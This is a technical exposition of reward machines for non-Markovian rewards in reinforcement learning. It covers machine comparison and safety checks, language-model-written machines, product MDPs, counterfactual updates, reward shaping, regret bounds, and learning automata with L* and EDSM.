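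The guarantee depends on tracking which formulas hold, but a machine that outputs only the total reward may need fewer states. Suppose one formula gives a reward of 1 when the number of door openings is even, and another gives 1 when it is odd. The agent then earns 1 at every step. A one-state machine can output this reward, but the construction has two reachable states.

Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues wanted designers to be able to use any notation without needing a separate learning algorithm for each. They proposed automatically translating every notation into a reward machine, which serves as a "normal form". Besides the logics above, they include parts of Golog, a programming language for agents, and of TLA+, a language for designing concurrent systems. The translation first turns each formula into a DFA. It then runs the DFAs in parallel and adds up the rewards for those that accept.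 A designer can therefore specify one part of a reward with a regular expression and another in LTLf.

This is a common format but not yet a normal form, because two formulas for the same reward can produce different machines. Reducing each machine to its smallest equivalent removes the difference.

### Comparing two machines

Once a reward is written as a finite-state machine, a program can check its properties before any training. For example, a designer can write the same rule twice, perhaps in two notations, and use the program to check whether the two versions agree. If they don't, the program can return the shortest history on which they differ.

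For example, the program can compare the strict coffee machine with one for a looser rule. Brafman and colleagues illustrate past-time rewards with the condition that somebody has asked for coffee in the past and the robot has coffee now. Applied to deliveries, this condition gives a machine with two states, "never asked" and "asked". The machine moves to "asked" at the first request and stays there, and every later delivery earns 1. The program searches the pairs of states that the two machines can reach together. Each cell below gives the next pair, followed by the strict and the loose reward.

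| Strict state, loose state | On r | On d |
|---|---|---|
| no request, never asked (start) | open request, asked; 0 and 0 | same pair; 0 and 0 |
| open request, asked | same pair; 0 and 0 | no request, asked; 1 and 1 |
| no request, asked | open request, asked; 0 and 0 | same pair; **0 and 1** |

On n, both machines stay in the same state and output 0. The search starts from the first pair and tries shorter histories before longer ones. It reaches the second pair after r and the third after r, d. The rewards first differ on r, d, d, where the loose rule gives a second reward for a second cup although only one person asked. The designer can then decide whether they intended this.

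If two machines with n and m states differ, they differ on some history of at most n + m − 1 steps. We can show this by grouping all n + m states by the outputs they give on inputs of up to k steps. If increasing k by one splits no group, no group will ever split again. There is one group at k = 0 and there are at most n + m groups in total, so the splitting stops by k = n + m − 1. The coffee machines have two states each, and the shortest history on which they differ has exactly three steps, the most the bound allows.

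Such a comparison would have been useful even for a published example. Brafman and colleagues want to reward a physician who repeatedly checks a patient (a) and then updates the record (b), and who uploads the records (c) from time to time and always at the end. Their LDLf formula is `⟨((a; b)*; c)*⟩end`, and the LTLf version they give for comparison has five conditions. The two agree if exactly one activity occurs at every step, but a history with a single idle step satisfies all five LTLf conditions and not the LDLf formula.

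### Looking for rewarded but unsafe histories

A designer may also want to know whether any rewarded history is unsafe. Suppose the coffee robot can break a vase, and let v mark a step in which it does. A safety automaton starts in "intact" and moves permanently to "broken" on v. The two-state coffee machine treats v like n. A program runs the two machines together and searches for a reachable step that starts in "broken" and earns a positive reward. It finds r, v, d, in which somebody asks for coffee, the robot breaks a vase, and the robot still earns 1 for the delivery.

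The designer can repair the machine by making it move to a terminal state with reward 0 when v occurs. The search then finds no rewarded history with a broken vase. This result holds in every environment and for every policy because the search covers all sequences of events. The search may also flag a sequence that cannot happen, which the designer can avoid by including an automaton for the sequences the environment allows.

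A clean result from the check applies only to the rewards and doesn't guarantee good behaviour. For example, a robot that expects no more requests loses no reward by breaking a vase.

Both searches take time roughly proportional to the number of reachable pairs and the number of input symbols. They are fast for small machines, but a machine built from a formula may be very large. For machines with counters or stacks, there may be no algorithm for such checks.

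### Machines written by language models

Language models can now write the machine from a description in English, which makes automatic checks more valuable. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, on twelve tasks in three simulated environments, with ten attempts per task. One task was to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order. The paper compared each machine the model wrote with one written by an expert.

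Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. In one setup, the model received the expert's list of events and wrote a small machine for each independent subgoal, and a program then combined the machines. All 120 attempts were correct. When the model instead had to write a single machine for the whole task, 87 of 120 were correct, and it failed all 30 attempts at three robot tasks whose subgoals can come in more than one order. When it wrote separate machines but also had to invent the events, 114 of 120 were correct. The other six were malformed, for example because one input led to two different next states. A program can detect that kind of error without an expert's machine.

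Parac, Ardon and colleagues compared the shortest successful event sequences of up to 15 steps. By the bound above, this is enough to determine whether two machines accept the same sequences as successful if they have at most 16 states in total. For larger machines, a search through pairs of states would give a definite answer.

Most designers who ask a language model for a machine have no expert version to compare it with. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write both the machines and the program code that detects events, while a second model criticized the drafts. People still had to step in for some tasks. In a task where the robot had to pick up a key and unlock a door, the first machine did not cover the case where the robot dropped the key. In some robot-arm tasks, the events were suitable but the rewards were poorly chosen, and the agent learned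 to grasp an object without moving it to its destination. For another 1,000 tasks, several open models wrote the machines and another language model judged them. Larger models scored better, but a judge's score is weaker evidence than an exact comparison.

An automatic search could have found the dropped-key error only if somebody had already thought to define dropping the key as an event. Loops that earn reward are easier to find, because a program can search the machine for cycles whose rewards add up to more than zero. In the corrected machine, picking up the key earns 0.1 and losing it subtracts 0.1, so the cycle adds up to zero. With discounting, the agent still gains slightly because the loss comes later than the gain, but repeating the cycle forever earns less than 0.1 in total.

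### Errors in the labels

All of these checks test the automaton, not whether the events it receives match what happened in the world. If the labelling function reports a delivery whenever the robot puts a cup down anywhere, the coffee automaton passes every check and the robot still learns the wrong task. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. A formal language removes ambiguity about how events combine, but the events themselves can still be ambiguous.

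Parac, Ardon and colleagues measured the effect of such errors. They had Gemma label camera images and trained agents with the expert's machines, so the results reflect errors in the labels and not in the machines. In one environment, a robot arm handles a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube. Gemma's labels were at least 97% accurate for the locks and for whether the cube was in the drawer. Its labels for whether the window was fully open were 59% accurate, which is worse than the 64% it would have scored by answering "no" every time.

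Success fell most on the task of closing the drawer and the window and then locking both, from 97% of episodes when agents trained with true labels to 53% when they trained with the model's labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same labelling model, so the labels were not the only cause of the drop.

Small error rates also add up over an episode, because one wrong label can leave the machine in the wrong state for many steps. In a grid world where the agent had to visit six objects in a partly fixed order, Parac, Ardon and colleagues flipped each true label with 2% probability. The machine entered a wrong state in 46% of episodes, and the success rate fell from 98% to 55%. The success rate rose back to 79% when the agent tracked a probability for each machine state instead of trusting every label.

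## Turning a regular reward into a Markovian one

The reward depends on the history, so algorithms for ordinary MDPs do not apply directly. If the labels are correct and the agent knows the reward machine, it can treat the machine state as part of the environment's state. This makes the reward Markovian, so the algorithms apply, but it enlarges the state space.

### The product MDP

The product MDP combines the environment with a reward machine that has states U, state-transition function δᵤ, state-reward function δᵣ and labelling function L:

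- Its states are the pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state, starting from (s₀, u₀).
- Its actions are the actions in A.
- Its transition probability P′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) is P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.
- Its reward R′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) is δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′).

If the machine has terminal states, Toro Icarte and colleagues also include pairs containing those states. Once the machine enters a terminal state, it stays there and every later reward is 0.

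Three corridor cells and two machine states give a product with six states. Only four can occur, because the agent always has coffee at the coffee machine C and never has any left after arriving at the office O. Each table entry below gives the next state and the reward.

| State | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| H, empty-handed (start) | C, carrying; 0 | O, empty-handed; 0 |
| C, carrying | C, carrying; 0 | H, carrying; 0 |
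| H, carrying | C, carrying; 0 | O, empty-handed; **1** |
| O, empty-handed | H, empty-handed; 0 | O, empty-handed; 0 |

In the original environment, moving right from the hall sometimes earned 0 and sometimes 1. In the product, these are moves from two different states, and each move has a fixed reward.

### Why policies keep their value

Every policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task. To prove this, take any history s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_t. The machine starts in u₀ and moves from uᵢ to uᵢ₊₁ = δᵤ(uᵢ, L(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)) at each step, so the history determines every machine state. Adding these states to the history gives exactly one product path, (s₀, u₀), a₀, (s₁, u₁), a₁, …, (s_t, u_t), and deleting them gives back the history. Histories and possible product paths therefore correspond one to one.

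Now let the agent follow any policy π, which may involve chance and depend on the whole history. If hᵢ is the history up to sᵢ, the probability of the full history is

π(a₀ | h₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | h₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The product path has the same probability because the agent chooses actions in the same way and P′ equals P as long as the machine state changes according to δᵤ. By the definition of R′, the rewards along both paths are also the same. Every sequence of rewards is therefore equally likely in both processes, so the expected returns are equal. The argument does not depend on discounting, so it also covers average rewards and sums over a fixed number of steps.

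The product is an ordinary finite MDP, so it has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current environment state s and machine state u. No policy for the original task can do better, even one that uses the entire history, because it would also do better in the product. The construction also works for machines with infinitely many states, but the product is then infinite too.

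### What one bit is worth in the corridor

Let V(s, u) be the highest expected return from the pair (s, u), with discount factor 0.9. If the agent fetches coffee when empty-handed and delivers it when carrying, the values satisfy four equations:

V(H, empty) = 0.9 · V(C, carrying)

V(C, carrying) = 0.9 · V(H, carrying)

V(H, carrying) = 1 + 0.9 · V(O, empty)

V(O, empty) = 0.9 · V(H, empty)

Substituting each equation into the one before gives V(H, empty) = 0.81 + 0.6561 · V(H, empty), so V(H, empty) = 0.81 / 0.3439 ≈ 2.36. The other values, in the order of the equations, are about 2.62, 2.91 and 2.12.

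This policy is optimal if no single change of action improves on these values. Going right when empty-handed in the hall would give 0.9 × 2.12 ≈ 1.91 instead of 2.36. Going back for coffee while carrying some would give 2.36 instead of 2.91. Walking into the wall at either end only delays the next delivery.

An agent that knows only its location earns 0 if it always makes the same move in the hall. It can do better by flipping a fair coin each time it is in the hall. Let x be its expected return from the hall when empty-handed, and y its expected return from the hall when carrying coffee. From either end, it returns to the hall on the next step, so

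x = ½ · 0.81y + ½ · 0.81x

y = ½ · 0.81y + ½ · (1 + 0.81x)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives y = x + ½. The first equation then becomes x = 0.81x + 0.2025, so x = 0.2025 / 0.19 ≈ 1.07.

If the agent goes left with probability p, the same calculation gives x = 0.81 · p(1 − p) / 0.19, which is highest for a fair coin (p = ½). One bit of memory therefore more than doubles the best return possible without it.

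### The cost of planning

The product has |S|·|U| states. Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, starts with a guess for the value of each state and repeatedly recomputes all the values from equations like those above. One round takes at most about |S|²·|A|·|U| operations. This number grows only linearly with |U| because the machine has one possible next state for each transition in the environment. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy depends on the discount factor and the size of the rewards, but not directly on the number of states.

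OfficeWorld has 108 cells. Its product with a two-state machine for the coffee task has 216 states, and its product with the 1,024-state machine for visiting ten rooms in any order has 110,592.

Planning for several rewards at once can take a lot of computation, because running their automata in parallel can multiply their numbers of states. If the automata have m₁, …, mₙ states, planning in an environment with |S| states involves up to |S| · m₁ · … · mₙ states. Ten two-state automata can therefore increase the number of states by a factor of 1,024. The agent generally cannot avoid this by planning for each reward separately and adding the values. Each value is calculated as if the agent could devote all its actions to one reward, so the sum may be more than any single policy can achieve.

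If the agent has only one task in each episode, the machines' sizes add instead of multiplying. The agent tracks only the machine for the current task, so ten two-state machines give 20 states in total.

### Using each step more than once

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to learn by acting. Q-learning stores an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in the product state (s, u) and acting optimally afterwards. After a step to (s′, u′) with reward r, it moves the estimate a fraction of the way, called the learning rate, towards r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′), where the maximum is over the next action a′. If the agent keeps trying every action in every product state, and the learning rate decreases suitably, the estimates converge to the correct values.

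Plain Q-learning on the product wastes information because it learns about the environment separately for each machine state. For example, an agent that finds its way to the office without coffee learns nothing about how to get there with coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this with counterfactual updates. After each real transition (s, a, s′), the agent uses the machine to calculate what the reward and next machine state would have been from each machine state ū, and updates q(s, ū, a) accordingly.

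Suppose the agent in the corridor starts by going right, from the hall to the office, and earns nothing. The machine shows that the same move would have earned 1 if the agent had been carrying coffee. If all estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is ½, the estimate for going right while carrying coffee rises to ½, so the agent begins learning to deliver coffee before it has ever picked any up.

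These updates are valid because the machine state doesn't affect the environment's transitions. As *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) explains, the observed transition is a valid sample for every machine state, so Q-learning still converges under its usual conditions. The updates would be invalid if, for example, the robot slipped more often while carrying coffee and S recorded only its location, because P would no longer describe the environment correctly.

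The method requires a learning algorithm that can use transitions its own policy did not produce. *Do It for HER* (2026) combines it with another way of reusing data, hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating them as attempts at a different goal. For an automaton with |U| states, each recorded run produces 2|U| artificial ones.

### Shaping rewards with the machine

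If a task gives its only reward at the end, an agent may explore for a long time before earning it. Potential-based shaping adds intermediate rewards without changing which policies are optimal. The designer assigns each product state (s, u) a number Φ(s, u), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′, u′) − Φ(s, u) to the reward for each transition from (s, u) to (s′, u′).

If Φₜ is the potential after t steps, the discounted additions over a run are γΦ₁ − Φ₀, γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁, γ³Φ₃ − γ²Φ₂, and so on. In an infinite run with bounded potentials, these sum to −Φ₀ because all the other terms cancel, so every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount. If an episode ends after T steps, the sum also includes γᵀΦ_T, which can differ between policies. For this reason, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, the potential of every terminal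 state must be zero.

Camacho and colleagues calculate potentials from a simple reward machine alone. They run value iteration on the machine as if the agent could trigger any event, and set Φ to minus the resulting value. In the OfficeWorld task of delivering coffee without stepping on a decoration, with discount factor 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the agent has coffee, −1 once it has coffee, and 0 at the end. The shaped reward is 0.09 for each step spent without coffee, 0 for picking up the coffee, 0.1 for each step spent with it, and 2 for delivering it.

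Shaping adds exactly 0.9 to the return of every policy. An agent that steps on a decoration before getting coffee now earns 0.9 instead of 0. So does an agent that wanders around forever without coffee, because its rewards sum to 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.9. Delivering the coffee is still better than either.

This form of shaping provides the guarantee, but not every bonus based on a reward machine does, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each step that ends at the coffee machine. The agent can then earn a return of 5 by going there and walking into the wall forever. Delivering coffee as before earns only (0.5 + 0.81) / 0.3439 ≈ 3.81, so the bonus has changed the optimal policy.

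Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested a hierarchical method. For each move from one machine state to another, the agent learns a separate policy to make that move as quickly as possible, and a higher-level policy chooses between them. The method can settle on a suboptimal solution. In OfficeWorld, the agent goes to the nearest coffee machine even when using one further away would make the whole trip shorter.

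Tabular Q-learning on the product converges to an optimal policy, and it still does with counterfactual updates, potential-based shaping or both. The hierarchical method has no such guarantee, and none of these methods has one when neural networks replace the tables.

### Experiments with known machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods experimentally in a 2022 journal paper. In OfficeWorld, they tested agents on four tasks and reported results from 60 runs. Counterfactual updates led to optimal behaviour much sooner than plain Q-learning on the product. The hierarchical method learned fastest at first but settled on slightly worse policies. The advantage over plain Q-learning was larger in a grid world based on Minecraft, where rewards were rarer and the agent had to collect materials and make objects.

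The largest difference came in a simulation of a two-legged running robot called Half-Cheetah. The robot received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points, minus a small penalty for using force, and had 1,000 steps per episode. Over 20 runs, agents with counterfactual updates completed an average of 9 laps by the end of training, and hierarchical agents about 6. The hierarchical agents ran at full speed to each point and overshot it, while the agents with counterfactual updates learned to slow down before turning. Without either method, the underlying algorithm did no better than random behaviour, even after 30 million steps.

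In another task, the robot had to pass a series of points and earned a reward of 1,000 only at the last one. Counterfactual updates helped little here because pretending the machine was in a different state rarely produced a reward. Some runs reached the end in 120 steps, but the results were unreliable. The hierarchical agents took fewer than 90 steps.

Counterfactual updates require more computation per step. Average training time rose from 2.5 to 11.9 seconds for one OfficeWorld task, and from 1.3 to 49.2 minutes for ten Minecraft tasks learned together, where each step produced an update for every state of all ten machines.

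Shaping had mixed results. Camacho and colleagues found that it sped up learning in two grid worlds but not in a continuous environment where they used neural networks. In later experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, it made every method worse when agents learned several tasks in that continuous environment. *RECREG* (2026), which studies learning under safety rules, used potentials based on distances in the automaton. One algorithm settled on a suboptimal policy, and another learned a policy so cautious that it earned no reward. Shaping preserves the optimal policies but doesn't ensure that an agent finds one in the available time.

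### How much exploration a known machine saves

Regret measures how much reward an agent loses while learning, which a proof of convergence does not show. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) defines it as T times the best possible average reward per step, minus the total reward the agent collects in T steps. The agent sees the machine state at every step but does not know the environment's transition probabilities.

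The bounds depend on the diameter D of the product. This is the expected number of steps needed to get from one product state to another by the fastest policy, for the pair of states where this number is largest. UCRL2, a standard exploration algorithm, treats the product as a plain MDP. Ignoring constants, its regret with high probability is at most about

D · √(|S||U||A|T · (|S||U| + log T)).

Bourel and colleagues modify UCRL2 to estimate the environment's transition probabilities only once, and not separately for each machine state. For deterministic machines, their regret is at most about

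D · √(|S||A|T · (|S| + log T)).

The bound is smaller by a factor of |U| for moderate T and √|U| for very large T. With the 1,024-state machine for visiting ten rooms, these factors are 1,024 and 32.

The savings can be even larger if only a few machine states can follow each state. Bourel and colleagues replace D in the main term with a restricted diameter, which covers only journeys between product states whose machine states can come next from a given state. For example, if the machine states form a ring and each event moves the machine one place along, D grows with |U| but the restricted diameter does not. In such cases the improvement can reach |U|² for moderate T and |U|^1.5 for large T.

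They also prove that for any algorithm, there are environments with deterministic machines where expected regret is at least a constant times √(D|S||A|T), even if the agent knows the machine and its rewards. |U| does not appear in this formula, but a larger machine can still make the task harder by increasing D.

In a probabilistic reward machine, the same event can lead to different next states, as when a key sometimes fails to turn. The agent must therefore also estimate the machine's transition probabilities. The bound by Bourel and colleagues still improves on the plain bound, because the errors from the environment and the machine add instead of multiplying.

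Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, assume that the agent knows the machine's probabilities and acts in episodes of n steps. For large enough T, their algorithm's regret is at most about √(n|S||A|T), ignoring logarithms, which matches the known lower bound for deterministic machines. They compare this with √(n|S||U||A|T), the best possible guarantee for an algorithm that must work on every MDP with |S||U| states. Such an algorithm may do better than its guarantee on an actual product of an environment and a reward machine. Bourel and colleagues note that the hardest MDPs used to prove such bounds are not products of this kind.

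Lin and Zhang also show that an agent can explore before it knows the reward. After a number of episodes polynomial in |S|, |A|, n and the largest possible return, it has learned the environment well enough to plan for any history-dependent reward. Planning for an arbitrary reward may still be hard, but value iteration on the product is enough for a reward machine.

### Learning the environment only once

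The QR-Max algorithm by Trapasso and colleagues applies the same idea to discounted rewards. It builds on R-Max, which assumes that unfamiliar actions lead to the highest possible return until the agent has tried them often enough to estimate their effects. On the product, R-Max has to try each combination of environment state, machine state and action m times, for a total of |S||U||A|m trials. QR-Max counts trials in the environment and the machine separately. If the machine is deterministic, one observation of each machine transition is enough, and the total falls to |S||A|m + |S||U|.

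For OfficeWorld with four actions, a ten-state machine and m = 39, the value Trapasso and colleagues use, this reduces the number of trials from 168,480 to 17,928. They prove that, with high probability, the number of steps on which QR-Max acts noticeably worse than optimally is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

QR-Max requires the current machine state as input but does not need the machine's transition function in advance. A variant called QR-MaxRM is given the machine in advance and adds counterfactual updates. The table shows the number of steps, averaged over ten runs, that each algorithm took to learn a policy statistically indistinguishable from the optimal one.

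| Task | R-Max on the product | Q-learning with counterfactual updates | QR-Max | QR-MaxRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a letter and coffee, 10 × 10 grid | 49,759 | 162,040 | 14,483 | 4,150 |
| OfficeWorld with costly obstacles, 12 × 9 grid | 272,080 | 225,140 | 24,222 | 3,125 |
| Choose between two coffee machines, 15 × 15 maze | 82,000 | 9,910,340 | 20,150 | 5,630 |

QR-Max needed between 3 and 11 times fewer steps than R-Max, and QR-MaxRM between 12 and 87 times fewer. In the maze, coffee from the nearer machine earned a reward of 1 and coffee from the other earned 1,000. Q-learning with counterfactual updates kept returning to the nearer machine for millions of steps. Counterfactual updates let the agent learn more from each step, but they do not make it explore new places.

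## Learning an unknown reward automaton

Even QR-Max must be given the current machine state. An agent without that information observes only its own steps and their rewards, so it has to infer the automaton before it can plan or learn on the product MDP. Researchers have adapted two older techniques to this problem. In L*, the learner chooses which sequences to query, while in state merging it generalizes from sequences it has already stored.

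### L*: learning by asking

Dana Angluin published L* in 1987. In L*, a learner puts two kinds of questions to a teacher who knows a regular language. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether its guessed automaton is right, and the teacher replies "yes" or gives a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

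The learner maintains two sets of strings, *access words* and *test words*. Each access word leads to a different state of the automaton under construction, and the test words are continuations that tell these states apart. The learner treats two strings as equivalent for now if the teacher gives the same answer for both when every test word is appended in turn. This is the Myhill–Nerode test with a short list of continuations instead of every possible one.

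The sets are *closed* if every one-symbol extension of an access word is equivalent to some access word. If an extension is not equivalent to any access word, the learner adds it as a new one. Once the sets are closed, the learner can build an automaton whose states are the access words. Reading symbol a in state q leads to the access word equivalent to qa, and a state accepts if its access word is in the language.

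In the corridor, let c, h and o stand for arriving at the coffee machine, the hall and the office. The target language contains the strings whose last step earns a reward of 1. For now, the teacher applies the coffee rule to any string, even one the agent could not produce by walking the corridor.

1. The learner starts with the empty string ε as its only access word and only test word. None of the strings c, h and o earns a reward, so all three are equivalent to ε. The first guess has one state and never gives a reward.
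2. The teacher returns the counterexample c, h, o.
3. The learner replaces longer and longer beginnings of the counterexample with the access word for the state that its guess reaches, which is always ε. This produces the strings cho, ho, o and ε. Only the first earns a reward, so the answer changes when c disappears. The learner adds c as an access word and ho as a test word.
4. The string co now matches neither access word, so the learner adds it too. After that the sets are closed.

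| Access word | Reward at its end | Reward after adding h, o | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | empty-handed |
| c | 0 | 1 | carrying |
| c, o | 1 | 0 | just delivered |

The second guess is correct. It has the three states that a DFA for the corridor needs.

In step 3, a binary search can find where the answer changes, so a counterexample of length m takes only about log₂ m membership queries. Any two access words differ on some test word, so they lead to different states of the smallest correct DFA. If that DFA has n states, there are at most n access words. Every counterexample adds at least one, so the learner needs at most n guesses.

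### EDSM: merging stored traces

State merging learns from stored traces without a teacher. The algorithm first arranges the traces in a tree with one state for each distinct prefix. This tree reproduces the records but makes no predictions for histories the agent hasn't seen. To get those predictions, the algorithm merges pairs of states, provided that no merged state contains both a rewarded and an unrewarded history. Because a DFA has only one next state for each symbol, merging two states also forces their successors on the same symbol to merge, and so on down the tree.

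There are usually many pairs of states that could be merged, so the order of merging matters. Evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), which Lang, Pearlmutter and Price published in 1998, gives priority to merges supported by more of the labelled data.

Suppose the agent in the corridor has stored two traces. Going straight to the office (o) earned 0, and the path c, h, o, h earned 0, 0, 1, 0. After the second path, the agent is in the hall without coffee, so the state at the end of that path should merge with the start state. But the traces are also consistent with merging it with the state after c, h, in which the agent is carrying coffee, because neither trace shows what the next visit to the office would earn.

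If the algorithm makes this wrong merge, the automaton predicts a reward for every later visit to the office, and an agent that acts on this prediction will go back and forth between the hall and the office. The wrong merge also prevents the correct merge with the start state, because the merged state predicts a reward for going to the office, while going there from the start earned nothing.

As Gaon and Brafman note, a wrong merge does more damage the earlier it happens. Every later merge has to be compatible with it, so the algorithm may keep equivalent states separate or merge states that differ. It can recover only by starting again with more data.

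### Combining automata learning with reinforcement learning

Gaon and Brafman built one reinforcement learning algorithm around each technique. The EDSM version starts by running Q-learning or R-max on the original states. After a fixed number of episodes, and once it has enough rewarded traces, it runs EDSM on its stored traces to produce a DFA. It adds the DFA's state to the environment's state, continues learning, and later repeats the process with more traces.

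In the L* version, the agent has to be its own teacher. To answer a membership query, it tries to act out the requested trace. If a random outcome takes it off the trace, it explores until the episode ends and then tries again. To answer an equivalence query, it searches its stored traces for a counterexample. If there is none, it uses the current automaton and keeps exploring until it finds a counterexample.

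A new automaton changes the state space, but the agent can still use its earlier experience. With Q-learning, it runs the stored traces through the new automaton and learns from them again. With R-max, it keeps its estimates of the environment's transition probabilities, because the automaton's transitions are deterministic and add no sampling error.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Gaon and Brafman prove that the L* version converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if the reward is regular, but they have no such theorem for the EDSM version. They argue that L* makes a bounded number of queries, the agent eventually answers each one, and with the correct automaton the problem is an ordinary MDP that the underlying algorithm can solve. The proof's four premises vary widely in strength.

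L* works only if rewards are deterministic. Suppose the agent receives a reward for only half of its deliveries to the office, at random. The strings cho, ccho and cccho should all lead to the same state, but the agent would record a random mixture of answers for them, and L* would keep adding states to explain the differences. Gaon and Brafman acknowledge that it is hard to tell a random Markovian reward from a non-Markovian one.

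Gaon and Brafman assume, mainly for efficiency, that the agent can distinguish reward types. The theorem holds without this assumption. An agent that sees only the total reward can treat each total as a separate type. The histories that earn a given total still form a regular language, although the automaton may be larger.

**The agent never stops exploring.** The underlying algorithm must choose every action in every state with at least some fixed positive probability. Otherwise the agent may keep a wrong automaton forever because it never encounters a counterexample. This condition is easy to satisfy, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a counterexample quickly. If an agent in the corridor acts randomly on 10% of its steps, it makes a given non-preferred move with probability 0.05. A counterexample that requires five such moves in a row then has a chance of about one in 3.2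 million per attempt.

The assumption that every queried trace can happen appears only in the proof, where each step of a requested trace has a positive probability of going as required. But L* chooses strings without regard to the environment. In the corridor, the final table contains answers for 20 strings, 12 of which are impossible. For example, the string c, o is impossible because the agent cannot get from the coffee machine to the office without passing through the hall. The published algorithm would keep trying to produce this trace forever.

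The implementation instead stops after k attempts and labels the trace negative, meaning unrewarded. Gaon and Brafman do not explain this choice. However, L* cannot continue without an answer, and a negative label does no harm if the trace is impossible, because the agent can never earn a reward from it.

If the agent gives up only on impossible traces, L* still converges. The environment has finitely many states, so the possible traces form a regular language, and so do the possible traces that earn the reward. But the automaton may be larger. For the corridor, it has six states instead of three because it must also track the agent's location to reject impossible moves.

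Traces that are possible but unlikely are a bigger problem. If each step succeeds with probability 0.6, the agent completes a 10-step trace about once in 165 attempts and a 20-step trace about once in 27,000. If the agent fails k times to complete a rewarded trace, L* receives a false answer and has no step for withdrawing it. This can happen for any fixed k, so the theorem does not cover the implementation in environments where attempts can fail.

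### Levers and robots

Gaon and Brafman tested all four combinations of Q-learning or R-max with L* or EDSM. Their first environment was the bandit task, which has several levers. They tried four rewards: the original (for pulling lever 1 four times, then lever 3), the same reward delayed by three steps, a reward for pulling lever 3 twice and then lever 2, and a combination of the first and third. Training lasted 4 million steps, in episodes of 20 steps. Every 100,000 steps, they averaged the reward of the current best policy over 20 trials.

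L* did much better than EDSM here. EDSM often produced automata that had too many states or misrepresented the reward, and the agent collected less reward while using them. Agents given the correct automaton in advance were optimal at the first test, so the difficulty was finding the automaton.

The second environment was a 5 × 5 grid with two stains to clean and two fruits to put in a basket. A move went in the intended direction with probability 60% and to each side with probability 20%. Cleaning, picking up and putting down each failed 40% of the time. Every move and every illegal action incurred a penalty of 1. Episodes lasted at most 60 steps, and each of the 11 runs lasted 25 million steps.

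| What earned the reward | With EDSM | With L* |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a fruit once all stains are clean | close to optimal with R-max after about 8 million steps | no significant progress with R-max |
| The same, but only for the first fruit and three steps late | optimal with Q-learning after about 3 million steps; slow improvement with R-max | poor with Q-learning; no convergence with R-max |
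| Picking up a fruit right after two moves to the right | stuck on a policy that earns a single reward | optimal after about 10 million steps |
| The first and third conditions together | two rewards with R-max, one with Q-learning | two rewards with R-max, half of the available rewards with Q-learning |

Gaon and Brafman conclude that L* suits short, simple rewards and that EDSM is better for the more realistic robot world, although L* clearly outperformed EDSM on the third reward.

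The reversal occurs mainly because membership queries are harder to answer in the grid than in the bandit. In the bandit, the agent can answer any query at the first attempt by pulling the levers in the requested order. In the grid, it has to reproduce an exact sequence of positions and outcomes despite frequent slips, so many queries go unanswered and are labelled negative. Gaon and Brafman report that L* slowly built a large automaton that overfitted the particular map, as one would expect if it was also learning which movements are impossible.

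EDSM can use any trace the agent produces, and even a rough automaton often led to a decent policy. The third reward probably suited L* because it depends only on the last three actions, so short test words are enough to separate the states.

These results required considerable tuning. Gaon and Brafman gradually shortened the traces towards the length of the shortest rewarded one and kept only 1,000 unrewarded traces. They treated any automaton with more than 20 states as a failure and ran the algorithm again on shorter traces. In some cases, plain R-max beat the versions that learned automata, because good paths through the grid did not require two different actions in the same state. This happened much less often in preliminary tests on larger grids. Plain Q-learning usually fluctuated without settling on a policy, and they are not sure why it did not learn a good path too.

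Exploration was another weakness. Once Q-learning finds one rewarded path, it tends to repeat it, so the automaton learner gets few new traces. Gaon and Brafman suggest taking only random actions in some episodes, or choosing actions that would help EDSM decide between possible merges.

Rens and colleagues make membership queries easier to answer by assuming that the agent knows the environment's transition probabilities. Before each attempt, a planner calculates which actions are most likely to produce the requested sequence, or which produce it in the fewest steps on average. An added "reset" action lets the agent return to the start at any time. L*'s table stores rewards instead of yes-or-no answers, so the algorithm learns a Mealy machine directly. If the agent earns less using a guessed machine than a domain expert considers achievable, it acts at random until it finds a counterexample.

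### Noisy rewards

Later methods each remove one of these algorithms' assumptions but usually add another. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, first published in 2022, allows random rewards if the learner knows how far they can deviate from their mean. If this limit is ε, a single reward that differs from a guessed machine's prediction by more than ε is again enough to refute the machine.

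When this happens, the learner first tries to correct the predicted amounts without changing the machine's structure. If no amounts fit, a constraint solver searches for the smallest machine that agrees with all stored counterexamples to within ε, trying one state, then two, and so on.

The agent must be able to tell different rewards apart despite the noise. If one reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and another between 0.1 and 0.2, a prediction of 0.5 is within ε = 0.5 of every sample from both, although their means are 0.5 and 0.15. If no two rewards can be confused in this way and the agent keeps exploring, the learned machine converges to the correct mean rewards and the agent converges to an optimal policy.

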